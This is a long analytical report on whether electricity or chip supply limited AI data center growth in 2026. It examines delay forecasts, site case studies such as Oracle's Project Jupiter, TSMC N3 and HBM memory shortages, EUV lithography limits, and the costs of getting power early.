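Growth in AI capacity had not flattened by late 2026, as it would have under a hard cap on power. But capacity can double in a year even when an input is short, so growth alone doesn't show which input is limiting. If running capacity rises from 10 GW to 20 GW, the total is the same whether another 10 GW of chips sits idle for lack of power or another 10 GW of power goes unused for lack of chips.

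AI capacity can also grow without new electricity. If a cloud company puts AI servers in a hall it had planned to use for other computing, AI capacity rises but demand on the grid may barely change. Epoch AI had warned that this could push AI growth above its 2024 forecast. Part of the extra growth may have displaced other computing, which would be a sign that powered space was scarce.

Comparing the growth of power with the growth of chips is more informative, but it has the same weakness. If power doubles each year and efficiency improves by 40%, computing can grow 2.8-fold a year. The computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter grew about 2.5-fold a year, so power roughly kept up. However, companies plan their chip orders and data halls to match. If power is late, a company can cut its next chip order, and the two growth rates will stay close even though power limited both.

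## Delays at individual sites

The history of a single late site can sometimes show whether a lack of power held AI computing back, which national totals can't. In April 2026, news outlets warned that half of the data centers due to open in the United States that year would open late or not at all, largely for lack of electrical equipment. SemiAnalysis replied that most of that half had never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Neither side counted how many sites were late because they had no power.

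### Half of what?

The warning came from Sightline Climate (2026), a firm that sells data on energy projects. Early in 2026, it was tracking 777 data centers larger than 50 MW that developers had announced since 2024, with a combined capacity of 190 GW. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW, were due to open that year. Only about 5 GW was under construction, and developers had only announced the other 11 GW, although a large data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Sightline predicted that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 would not open by the end of the year.

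Those figures are worldwide, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's April 1 article used Sightline's figures for the United States, where about 12 GW was due and roughly a third of it was under construction. That third is about 4 GW, which is consistent with 5 GW worldwide because most of the sites under construction were American. The worldwide total of 16 GW and the US total of 12 GW therefore don't conflict. But the version that SemiAnalysis later criticized, with 5 GW out of 12 under construction, seems to compare a worldwide count with a US total.

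The headlines also went beyond Sightline's research, which had forecast delays and recorded only nine cancellations. Its forecast implied faster growth. If 50% to 70% of the 16 GW opened on time, 2026 would bring 8 to 11 GW, compared with nearly 6 GW in 2025. Sightline analyst Olivia Wang called 2025 a record year and expected 2026 to beat it, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

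Sightline's forecast is hard to reconcile with its own construction count. If builders had not started on 11 of the 16 GW and needed at least a year to build it, almost 70% of the capacity would be late. Sightline either expected builders to work much faster or suspected that some projects were further along than its data showed.

In July the energy data firm Currence published an outlook that reported the same finding. The figures that Patrizio (2026) quotes from it in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* match Sightline's, including the count of 777 projects, so they are not a second measurement.

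### Checking progress by satellite

The *Financial Times* reported a similar share in mid-April, using data from SynMax, a firm that monitors energy projects by satellite. SynMax estimated that about 40% of US data centers due in 2026 would open more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026).

As SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* explains, the firm records when builders clear the land and when the first structure goes up. It then estimates an opening date from how long earlier projects took. It does not interview developers or read permits, so a company can't improve its estimate by claiming to be on schedule. The companies still supply the date that a site has to miss to count as late. SynMax published estimates for four buildings that month:

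| Building | Land cleared | Announced opening | SynMax's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC01 | September 2025 | June 2026 | April 2027 |
| CLT04 | March 2026 | June 2026 | December 2027 |
| CMH-02-1 | July 2025 | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| CMH-02-2 | February 2026 | December 2027 | May 2027 |

By these estimates, a building takes 15 to 21 months from land clearing to opening. CLT04 was due to open less than four months after clearing began, so its announced date was already impossible when work started. SynMax still counts it as more than 17 months late. The two CMH-02 buildings share a campus, but one is six months late and the other is more than seven months early.

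The article's most prominent example was a 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Oracle is developing for OpenAI. The campus was due in the second half of 2026. By early April, builders had cleared six plots for its ten buildings, but only one showed signs of construction. SynMax thought one building might open by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. At another OpenAI site, in Milam County, Texas, a single building was going up on a campus planned for 1.2 GW.

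OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy, which is developing the Milam County site, said they were on schedule. They and SynMax could both be right if the companies' schedules promised only the first building in 2026. By autumn, SB Energy had contracts for 8.8 GW of computing sites but had started building only a very small part of that and had no data center in operation, according to 卜's *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg column.

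Delfineo (2026), a summary of the *Financial Times* article, attributes the delays to shortages of electricians and pipefitters, strained grids, missing turbines and transformers, slow permits and local opposition, but does not give the share due to each. It also reports SynMax's estimate that more than 60% of the projects due in 2027 had not started construction. Those projects are not necessarily late. If a building takes 15 to 21 months, one due in December 2027 could start between March and September 2026 and still be on time.

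By June, SynMax's findings were more mixed. Its *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* found several projects running ahead of public expectations for the next few quarters, but also found that companies had put off about 4.5 GW to late 2027. Half of the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared land by June 2024. Many of those due in the last quarter of 2027 had not at the same point before their due date, which suggests the worst delays may still be to come.

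### SemiAnalysis's reply

Knuhtsen and colleagues answered the reports in June, objecting mainly that the totals included projects that existed only as announcements. Data City, a planned 5 GW campus in Texas, was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026, but satellite images showed no construction and the developer's website had little except a contact button. APR Energy announced a 400 MW Texas campus in June 2025, with a first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for a customer. Building a data center can take more than four years from the purchase of the land.

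Announcing a project costs a developer almost nothing, as does filing a speculative connection request in Texas. SemiAnalysis therefore treats a project as high-risk until the developer has secured at least two of land, a source of power and permits. It dates the weaker projects to 2028 or later, so their failure does not reduce capacity in 2026. Manufacturers lose no orders either, because the developers had not placed any.

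Knuhtsen and colleagues also pointed to their own higher count of sites under construction and to how little their forecast for the end of 2026 had changed. They didn't deny that electrical equipment was scarce. Grid connections took 7 to 10 years in some cities, and several large manufacturers had sold their main products three to four years ahead. But experienced builders were ordering transformers before construction began, buying from Chinese suppliers and using prefabricated modules that needed less labor on site. Buyers of on-site power systems were paying 10% to 15% up front to hold a place in the queue. Companies with less cash couldn't compete for those places.

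The stable forecast is weaker evidence than SemiAnalysis suggests. A site that is announced for 2026 and opens in 2028, as SemiAnalysis forecast, would be two years late by Sightline's measure but on time by SemiAnalysis's. The forecast can therefore stay nearly unchanged even if 40% of sites miss their announced dates. SemiAnalysis also counts as a success the match between its 1.7 GW estimate for the cloud company CoreWeave at the end of 2026 and CoreWeave's own guidance, but in June both figures were still forecasts.

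SemiAnalysis sells a rival dataset, and much of its article advertises it. Its competitors have the same incentive, and SynMax's post about the *Financial Times* story ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration. But SemiAnalysis has the better measure of whether power limits AI, because missing an impossible date in a press release doesn't reduce computing capacity if nobody had bought chips to install at the site.

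### What the later data shows

Sightline's count of sites under construction was almost certainly too low. The sites Epoch AI tracks had gained roughly 9 GW of IT power by late November 2026. Builders could hardly have opened that much if they had been working on only 5 GW in February and needed a year or more to finish.

Other counts of construction were also much higher. The property firm JLL found more than 66 GW under construction in North America in the first half of 2026, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Demand Doubles as Frontier Markets Surge*. Sightline's US figures total about 10 GW, with 4 GW due in 2026 and 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW due in 2027, a figure that Futurism (2026) took from Bloomberg. JLL's total includes sites due after 2027, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

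Sightline may also miss finished sites. The Tribune's *AI-driven data centre demand far outstrips supply despite record hyperscaler spending* reports that the investment bank Jefferies counted 8.9 GW of data centers that became operational in 2025, while Sightline's figure was nearly 6 GW. Jefferies put demand that year at 21.1 GW and blamed the shortfall of about 12 GW on the supply chain. The shortfall is the difference between demand and the capacity that opened, so it doesn't show that any site was late.

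Sightline and SynMax's prediction that many sites would miss their dates was better supported. In May, Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecast that only 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years would open on time. It still forecast that US data centers' power demand would rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027. In June, *America's Data Center Build-Out Is Falling Way Behind Schedule* (Blunt, 2026) reported that projects were falling further behind their targets. Microsoft's complaint in October about late capacity from third parties also suggests delays. Nobody has yet published a count of the sites due in 2026 that missed their dates, and SemiAnalysis's forecast of 21 GW of new US capacity for the year is also untested.

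The two sides agree that newer developers have the worst delays. First-time developers lead nearly half of the US project pipeline by capacity, according to BloombergNEF figures. Many of those projects would probably be delayed even with plenty of electricity.

### Project Jupiter: buildings without power

Oracle's Project Jupiter, an AI campus in southern New Mexico, has buildings but no electricity. It is planned for about 2.5 GW and will run AI systems for OpenAI. The developers decided to generate the power on site from natural gas, so they needed an air permit and a pipeline, and both ran late.

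Knuhtsen and colleagues traced the air permit through state filings. In November 2025 the developers applied to build two gas plants. A plant that could emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year needs a stricter permit, and the developers asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons. The state's environment department calculated the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, it postponed its decision from April to July. The developers also hadn't secured all their turbines, and one application listed two possible models "depending on availability for purchase." In April Oracle dropped the turbines and applied to use fuel cells made by Bloom Energy, which would emit about 37 tons a year.

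The fuel cells also run on gas. The pipeline company, Transwestern, had agreed to deliver it by August 15, 2026. New Mexico's land commissioner refused to let the pipeline cross state land in March and again in July. She objected to its emissions and water use and saw "no significant benefits for state lands," according to *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026). Transwestern then moved the delivery date to February 1, 2027.

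The new date looks optimistic. Transwestern had sought fast-track federal approval but failed to get clearance from the state's historic preservation office in time, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. The regulators asked for a route that avoided state land, and Transwestern said none was workable. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate of first power from 2027 to 2029. In June Oracle still told investors it would deliver capacity to its customer in the first half of 2027.

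New Mexico's supreme court then halted the air permit process in August (Davis, 2026, *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused*). The next month it rejected two challenges and let the process resume (KSFR, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*). A week later, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which could let it delay payments if events outside its control make the campus miss its 2028 target. Oracle said the project "remains on our planned schedule," but its shares fell more than 3% (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). Sending the notice despite the risk of worrying investors suggests that Oracle was less confident of the schedule than its statement implied.

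In October Oracle was considering trucking in gas, as it had done for more than a year at a data center in Salt Lake City (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*). Trucked gas could start up a building or two but not the whole campus. The pipeline would carry up to 400 million cubic feet a day, and a tanker truck of liquefied gas holds roughly 0.8 million, so replacing the pipeline would take about 500 truckloads a day. The first 100 MW would need about 20 a day.

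Work on Project Jupiter's on-site power plant had not begun by mid-October, according to *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026). On November 5, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality permit* (Gentin, 2026) reported that the developers had asked for the first time to postpone part of the air quality permit process, while the buildings they had put up still had no power.

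The delay is therefore due to a lack of power, but the site lacks power because it lacks approvals. Oracle had ordered 2.8 GW of fuel cells, more than the campus needs, and the pipeline's full flow would be only about 0.4% of the gas produced in the lower 48 states. Project Jupiter fits Aschenbrenner's warning about permits and climate commitments better than it fits the forecasts of a national shortage of generation.

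### New Jersey and Texas

Nebius, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, had a much smaller delay at its 300 MW site in New Jersey. The builder, DataOne, had never built a data center in the United States. In March 2025 it promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. The first 50 MW took six months instead of the planned four because several suppliers delivered late. The shell went up quickly, but fitting out the building took much longer. In September an executive said the 50 MW was almost ready, but the roof had only enough chillers for half of it.

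By mid-December about 25 MW was running. SemiAnalysis estimates that DataOne finished the first 50 MW in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months, which is still fast for the industry. Late equipment and slow installation and testing caused the delay. Knuhtsen and colleagues don't mention any wait for electricity.

In Denton, Texas, Core Scientific was converting a bitcoin mine into a data center for CoreWeave. Developers convert mines because they already have large grid connections, which avoids the wait for a new one. In late 2024 the company planned to start delivering space to CoreWeave by mid-2025. It then had permitting problems after expanding the project by 70 MW, and had to redesign equipment for Nvidia's GB200 systems. Later in 2025 it also blamed weather and construction for delays.

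The company had promised CoreWeave 250 MW across its sites by the end of 2025. In late October several buildings at Denton still had no chillers, and SemiAnalysis warned its clients that the deadline would slip. The firm suspects that an exploding transformer caused some of the delay, but that would be an equipment problem rather than a power shortage. Most of the delay came from redesign, permits and construction, so an early grid connection was not enough to open the site on time.

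### Late for want of power

Knuhtsen and colleagues picked these three cases to illustrate different kinds of delay, so the cases don't show how common each kind is. Power caused one of the three delays, at by far the largest site. A 2.5 GW campus may need its own pipeline or new transmission lines, while a 50 MW building can often use what is already there. Counting late sites without weighting them by size could therefore understate how much computing capacity is waiting for power.

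Satellite surveys can be misleading about both finished and unfinished buildings. Finished buildings with no electricity, like those at Project Jupiter, look on schedule. If a utility can't connect a site until 2028, the developer has little reason to finish the building in 2026, so slow construction may be a result of late power. Sightline found that a quarter of the projects due in 2026 had not disclosed how they would get electricity. Some probably had no source, but others may have been too speculative to need one.

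Slow transformer deliveries are better evidence for the prediction. Before 2020, a large transformer took 24 to 30 months to arrive. By 2026 it could take up to five years, according to Sightline data that The Standard cited from Bloomberg. AI data centers are supposed to be built in under 18 months. But because hyperscalers order early, leaving newcomers to wait, the shortage can delay many sites while holding back a much smaller share of the computing.

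Tenants of a delayed site have few alternatives. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that vacancy in the main US markets fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, and that local approvals had become a constraint on new sites, in addition to power and fiber. A long delay at a large campus is therefore likely to leave its tenant with less computing capacity than it planned.

Delays at individual sites support the milder prediction that some large campuses would get power years after their buildings were ready. They don't support the prediction of a national cap, because total capacity kept growing quickly even as many projects fell behind schedule. The projects due in late 2027 will be an early test of whether lengthening delays are starting to slow that growth.

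## Whether chips or power ran short first

A delayed data center holds back AI computing only if chips are ready to install in it. In 2024, chips were scarcer than buildings with power. In 2025, many buyers had more trouble finding buildings with power than getting chips, but by early 2026 chips were scarce again. That October, Morgan Stanley warned that manufacturers were making more chips than data centers could house.

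### From packaging to buildings

The chip shortage of 2024 was largely a shortage of packaging capacity. Packaging is the step that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC mounts the two side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them, a process it calls CoWoS. A finished processor can't be used for AI until it has gone through this step.

In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel put packaging first among the industry's past bottlenecks, followed by power and data centers. He considers packaging much simpler than making the chips. TSMC's customers also had alternatives for packaging. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, reports that Nvidia has used the packaging company Amkor, while Google and Amazon have begun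 to adopt a rival process from Intel.

Microsoft's main shortage had shifted from chips to power and space by the end of 2024, when Amy Hood said the company was short of both. The following autumn, Satya Nadella said Microsoft still had chips it couldn't plug in. At Amazon, Andy Jassy named both late chips and power as constraints in February 2025, and only later called power the biggest one.

Patel says he inferred from supply-chain data that Google had powered data centers without enough chips to fill them at about the time Microsoft had the opposite problem. By his account, Google raised its orders for its own TPU chips several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely to supply Anthropic. When it asked for more, TSMC could offer perhaps 5% to 10% extra for 2026. Google had to fill some of its data centers with Nvidia chips because it couldn't get enough TPUs.

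Timing explains part of the difference. The chips Microsoft had in storage came from earlier orders, while the ones Google couldn't get were for 2026. TSMC's order book can fill up months before any data center goes without chips.

### Why chips ran short in 2026

N3 is TSMC's 3-nanometer family of manufacturing processes. Until 2026 TSMC mostly used it to make chips for phones and PCs, above all for Apple. The main AI accelerators began moving to it in 2025, starting with Google's TPUs. Amazon's Trainium3 followed in early 2026, and Nvidia's Rubin was due later that year. The processors and network switches in Nvidia's new racks use N3 as well. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

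The N3 shortage probably hurt Google and Amazon more than Nvidia at first, because Nvidia's older Blackwell chips, which don't use N3, would still outsell Rubin in 2026.

TSMC couldn't expand quickly because it had spent too little earlier. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, from January 2026, points out that the company's capital spending fell in 2023 and 2024, as cloud companies were starting to spend heavily on AI. TSMC's spending rose 37% to $41 billion in 2025, and it planned $52 to $56 billion for 2026. But a new chip factory takes two to three years to build. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told investors that the 2026 budget would add almost nothing to that year's output and only a little to 2027's.

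In the meantime TSMC lacked the clean-room space to install more equipment, so it could only get more output from its existing factories. SemiAnalysis expected it to run its N3 lines at more than 100% of rated capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some production steps to other factories.

Phone makers were the most likely source of extra N3 wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. Phone makers were due to receive about 437,000 of them in 2026. If TSMC used a quarter of those for accelerators instead, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips. That would be enough for 2 GW of data centers by Patel's estimate of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, provided Nvidia could also get the memory.

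Memory was just as scarce. A gigawatt of Rubin systems needs about 170,000 memory wafers, three times the number of N3 wafers. HBM, a stacked form of DRAM, takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation arriving in 2026. Rubin also carries 50% more HBM than the first Blackwell chips, so demand for memory would grow even if Nvidia sold no more accelerators than before.

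SemiAnalysis calculated that a 25% fall in phone and PC shipments would free memory equal to nearly 80% of 2026 demand for HBM. Because HBM takes three times the wafer area, factories could turn that into only about 27% more HBM. SemiAnalysis expected a smaller fall in shipments, of 10% to 15%. A 10% fall would allow about 11% more HBM, and SemiAnalysis thought memory makers had already planned for a decline of that size.

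Memory makers also had less reason to switch production to HBM. HBM used to be more profitable than ordinary memory, but by March the price of ordinary memory had risen so far that it had become the more profitable of the two, at least for 2026. Buyers who wanted more HBM would have to pay more than the price in their existing contracts, and the next price negotiations were for 2027.

### "Silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck"

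Before committing to the 2026 budget, Wei asked the cloud companies that buy his customers' chips whether they would have enough electricity. One told him it had started working on power five or six years earlier. It said that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and that he should solve that first. Wei told investors in January that TSMC had also checked the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems, and had found no problem so far.

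The customer wanted more chips, so it had a reason to play down its trouble with power. Wei had a reason to be skeptical, because most of a chip factory's costs come from building and equipping it, and TSMC would still bear those costs if its customers had nowhere to install the chips. He said he was "very nervous" about the spending, so his decision to go ahead is better evidence than the customer's answer.

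Stratechery concludes that TSMC's caution cost the largest technology companies revenue in 2025. It quotes executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta saying on autumn earnings calls that they couldn't meet demand. Those quotations show a shortage of computing capacity but don't establish that a lack of chips caused it. On Amazon's call, chief executive Andy Jassy said the company had no difficulty buying Nvidia's chips. Stratechery's argument fits Google in 2025 much better than it fits Microsoft or Amazon.

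By 2026 the evidence for a chip shortage was stronger. In March Chiam and colleagues wrote that packaging and data center power had been the constraints in earlier years, but that "we are now firmly in the silicon shortage phase." SemiAnalysis repeated in June that chips had replaced power as the industry's limit. It had asked every small AI cloud company it knew for a modest cluster, and all were sold out.

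Rental prices also suggested that chips were scarce. Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and that customers paid around $2 in 2024. If Nvidia could supply unlimited numbers of newer, better chips, an H100 should rent for about $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. Instead, some AI developers signed contracts of two to three years at up to $2.40 an hour.

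A shortage of chips, buildings or power could each explain a high rent, because the customer is paying for a chip that is already housed and powered. The length of the contracts is better evidence of which was short. If new chips were plentiful and power was scarce, the owner of a hall full of H100s could earn more by replacing them with chips that do more work per watt. Committing the H100s for another three years gives up that chance. Some owners had no choice, since many older halls can't cool the newest racks, but the contracts still fit a shortage of chips better than a shortage of power.

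### The lithography ceiling

Patel expects that by 2028 or 2029 the limit on chips will move further down the supply chain, to the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. These machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and cost $300 to $400 million each, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. He estimates how many of them AI needs as follows.

An N3 wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, once for each of its finest layers. The 55,000 N3 wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin systems therefore need 1.1 million passes. Memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million. One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

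75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes a year

2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines

Patel rounds this up to 3.5 machines, which cost about $1.2 billion and can produce the chips for one gigawatt of data centers each year. Building that gigawatt costs about $50 billion. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 machines in early 2026. ASML could make about 70 that year, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. If all of them were used for AI chips, they could produce enough for 200 GW of data centers a year.

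SemiAnalysis itself forecasts that US data centers of all kinds will add 84 GW a year by 2030, which would take about 42% of the world's EUV lithography machines. RAND's growth curve implies that AI data centers worldwide would add about 133 GW in 2030, which would take two-thirds of the machines. One more year of growth at RAND's rate would add about 225 GW and need nearly all of them. Lithography could therefore stop exponential growth soon after 2030, but there would be enough machines to meet most forecasts for the years before then, unless phones and PCs keep a large share of them.

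Clean rooms and memory were tighter limits than lithography in the shortage of 2026. The lithography machines already in place could have made enough chips for more than 70 GW of new AI capacity a year if chipmakers had used them only for AI, several times what the industry was adding.

Patel's estimate doesn't account for the machines getting faster with each generation, so the real ceiling is probably higher. He doubts that ASML could simply build more, because the machines depend on specialized suppliers, such as Zeiss for the optics, that have not tried to expand on that scale.

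Patel's claim that chips will be the limit also requires power to grow faster than chip production. He argues that it can, because a chip factory takes two to three years to build and Amazon has finished data centers in as little as eight months. But this comparison understates how long new power can take. His own firm estimated in June that a new gas plant takes at least four years, longer than a chip factory, so his view depends on developers finding quicker sources of electricity.

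### The warning of October 2026

In autumn 2026 several analysts suggested that the shortage was about to reverse. The most widely repeated version is in Bryant's Bloomberg column of October 8, 2026, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*. He cites a Morgan Stanley report's claim that chip production had outgrown the space available to install the chips.

Morgan Stanley warned that US data centers would be 32 GW short of power over 2026 to 2028, or 34% of what they needed, according to 李's *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险*, a Chinese account of the bank's report. The estimate already allows for workarounds such as gas turbines and fuel cells, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026). In June the bank had put the comparable shortfall at about 11 GW.

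The estimated shortfall grew mainly because the bank expected more chips. A shortfall of 32 GW, equal to 34% of demand, implies demand of about 94 GW, up from 68 GW in June. That 26 GW increase is larger than the rise in the shortfall. Like the bank's earlier estimates, this one depends on chipmakers delivering those chips.

Morgan Stanley also thought the power shortage would have no material effect on its 2027 forecasts for Nvidia and Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips with Google. It considered delayed or canceled orders more likely for memory, optical parts and less efficient custom chips. It reasoned that customers with limited power would favor Nvidia because its chips produce more per gigawatt. It also thought some chips could go abroad, though it expected slow permits in Europe and political risk in the Middle East to limit how many. The bank cut its estimate of the US share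 of world computing from 60% to 55%.

By November Morgan Stanley sounded calmer. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026) reports that the bank expected about 5 GW of US capacity to be delayed by a year, to 2029, and thought AI companies' shares had fallen too far. The delayed capacity is about 5% of the demand implied by the bank's October figures.

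Real cases do support the report. Oracle's 1.3 GW Project Lighthouse in Wisconsin may not get full power until October 2028, or spring 2029 at worst, because the approval process for its transmission line had to restart. If Oracle takes delivery of servers on the original schedule, some will sit in racks without electricity.

Nvidia also reportedly warned in its latest results that shortages of land, power, buildings or capital could hold back its future performance. Companies list many risks that never materialize, so the warning is weak evidence that a shortage had arrived. Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's rent at data centers that SB Energy is developing is more revealing, because Nvidia evidently thought some customers needed help to get buildings finished. But a guarantee reassures lenders and doesn't speed up the delivery of transformers, which suggests that Nvidia was at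 least as worried about money as about electricity.

Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, described growing fear and exasperation among the people financing the boom. A developer that can't borrow can't finish a data hall or install the chips meant for it, even if the utility is ready to connect the site.

### Why equipment in storage proves little

卜 also reports that AI companies held nearly $350 billion of assets that were not yet in service. These can include buildings, cooling systems and electrical equipment as well as chips, so the $350 billion may not all be idle chips.

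Even the full $350 billion isn't surprising at the pace companies were building. The interviewer on Patel's podcast put the planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft at $600 billion, so $350 billion is about seven months' worth. At the cost Epoch AI estimated, $350 billion would pay for about 9 GW of complete data centers, roughly the capacity added in the first eleven months of 2026 at the sites Epoch AI tracks.

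Fast growth also guarantees a growing pile of uninstalled chips. Suppose that the total number of chips ever sold doubles each year and that none wear out. The share still waiting then depends only on how long installation takes:

| Time from sale to installation | Share of all chips sold that are not yet running |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 16% |
| 6 months | 29% |
| 1 year | 50% |
| 2 years | 75% |

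The number of idle chips doubles every year even when the wait holds steady at three months. Only a longer wait would be a sign of trouble, and even then the cause might be a missing network switch, a shortage of chillers (as at Nebius's New Jersey site), or a buyer who ordered early because prices were rising, rather than a lack of power.

Zitron (2026) makes the boldest claim about idle chips in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, arguing that buyers take years to install Nvidia's chips and that most of Microsoft's are probably in storage. He is a persistent critic of the AI industry and sells a newsletter about it. His evidence is that Microsoft was running only about 2.2 million AI chips, which used roughly 2 GW, while claiming about 12 GW of total capacity. Bloomberg also reported that only about 2 GW of the 12 was for AI-specific chips.

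Those figures suggest that Microsoft's headline number is a poor measure of its AI capacity. They don't suggest that the company had large numbers of chips in storage, since the other 10 GW could be running ordinary cloud services. The figures also don't show how many chips Microsoft had bought, and when Zitron first obtained the count, he couldn't tell whether it included chips set aside for OpenAI.

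Electricity use gives a rough check on how long equipment waited to be installed across the industry. Gartner's estimate of the power AI servers drew in 2025 is about 72% of the average rating of all the computing equipment sold by then, so at least that share must have been running. That puts the typical wait below six months. If installation had taken two years, only about a quarter of the equipment would have been running. This result depends on the accuracy of Gartner's estimate, and the wait could have lengthened in 2026.

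Large buyers also try not to hold spare chips, which lose value quickly. Bryant notes that Amazon usually buys servers and network equipment only "a few months" before a data center opens. If a building is late, Amazon can delay the order, so a power shortage might show up as weaker chip sales before unused chips piled up in warehouses.

### Orders were still rising

Chip sales had not weakened by October. TSMC's third-quarter revenue was a record, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that revenue was on course to grow 44% for the year in dollar terms. TSMC doesn't report how many accelerators it sells, and its revenue also includes phone chips and reflects price changes. According to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高*, 68% of third-quarter revenue came from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI. These sales rule out a collapse in orders,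 but they don't show how many of the chips were running, because TSMC gets paid even if the chips' final buyers have no powered site for them.

On its October 15 earnings call, TSMC said demand still exceeded supply after it had allowed for power, data center construction and customers' finances. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, a Korean account of the call, reports that the company had also sent a team to the United States to inspect the electricity supply and the building sites. TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, but Wei said he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because it was still large and customers kept raising their requests.

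TSMC had an incentive to sound confident, because Asian chip stocks fell sharply the day it spoke. But it had also raised its planned 2026 spending to between $60 billion and $64 billion, well above its January plan, and would lose heavily if it built factories for chips that nobody could use.

Computing was also still expensive to rent. Bryant, who was warning of too many chips, also wrote that SpaceX was charging "astronomical rates" for access to its computers. Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026), a newsletter issue from late October, reported that AWS was sold out into 2028. Like the H100 contracts, these reports show that working computers were scarce, but not whether the shortage was of chips or power.

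Buildings with power were also scarce. The main US markets had 10.9 GW of data center capacity in the first half of 2026, according to Vincent. At the 1.4% vacancy rate, only about 150 MW of it was available to rent, so a company with unexpected spare chips would have struggled to find somewhere to put them. The vacancy rate doesn't count halls that tenants have leased but not yet filled, so some halls may still have lacked chips.

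The evidence for late 2026 therefore points to two shortages at once. Some American projects had no power for the chips they were due to receive, and TSMC could not make all the chips its customers wanted. A full switch from a chip shortage to a power shortage looks more likely around 2028. 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC had moved its second Arizona factory's opening up to the third quarter of 2027 and planned to start production at an additional N3 factory in Taiwan in the first half of 2028. Those factories will raise chip supply about two years before a gas plant ordered in 2026 can open.

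## How data centers got power without waiting for the grid

Rabobank puts the wait for a grid connection at 36 to 84 months, against 12 to 24 months to build a data center, so developers had good reason to look for faster ways to get power. Many of the gas plants that utilities order are combined-cycle plants, which save fuel by using one turbine's exhaust heat to drive another, but they take years to build. A data center can get power sooner by running its own smaller, less efficient generators, or by using the existing grid and agreeing to cut back when supply is tight.

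On-site generation explains little of the growth before 2026. Every major AI cluster except xAI's still ran on grid power at the end of 2025 (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, 2025). The data centers that opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured their electricity in 2022 and 2023, before demand surged. Developers who joined the queue for grid connections later had more need of alternatives.

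### Why buyers pay extra for early power

Electricity costs AI companies much less than chips do, so they can afford to pay far more for it. Epoch AI argued this in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025), and Patel did so again in his March 2026 interview.

Take an Nvidia B300 system that draws 30.5 kilowatts for 16 chips, or about 1.9 kilowatts per chip. Suppose its owner pays an extra 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to get power early:

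1.9 kW × $0.05 per kWh ≈ $0.10 per hour

Owning and running the chip costs about $2.37 an hour, so the premium adds 4%, or about 5% with the power for cooling included. The price of electricity would have to rise by about $1.25 per kilowatt-hour, at least six times the average US price, to double the cost of the computing.

Patel gives the example of an H100 that costs $1.40 an hour. If the price of power doubled, the cost would rise 7%, to $1.50. He applies the same reasoning to power plants. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and he thinks AI companies could pay as much as $3,500. For an H100 that needs 1.7 kilowatts, the extra $2,000 per kilowatt comes to $3,400, or about 8 cents an hour over five years, before interest.

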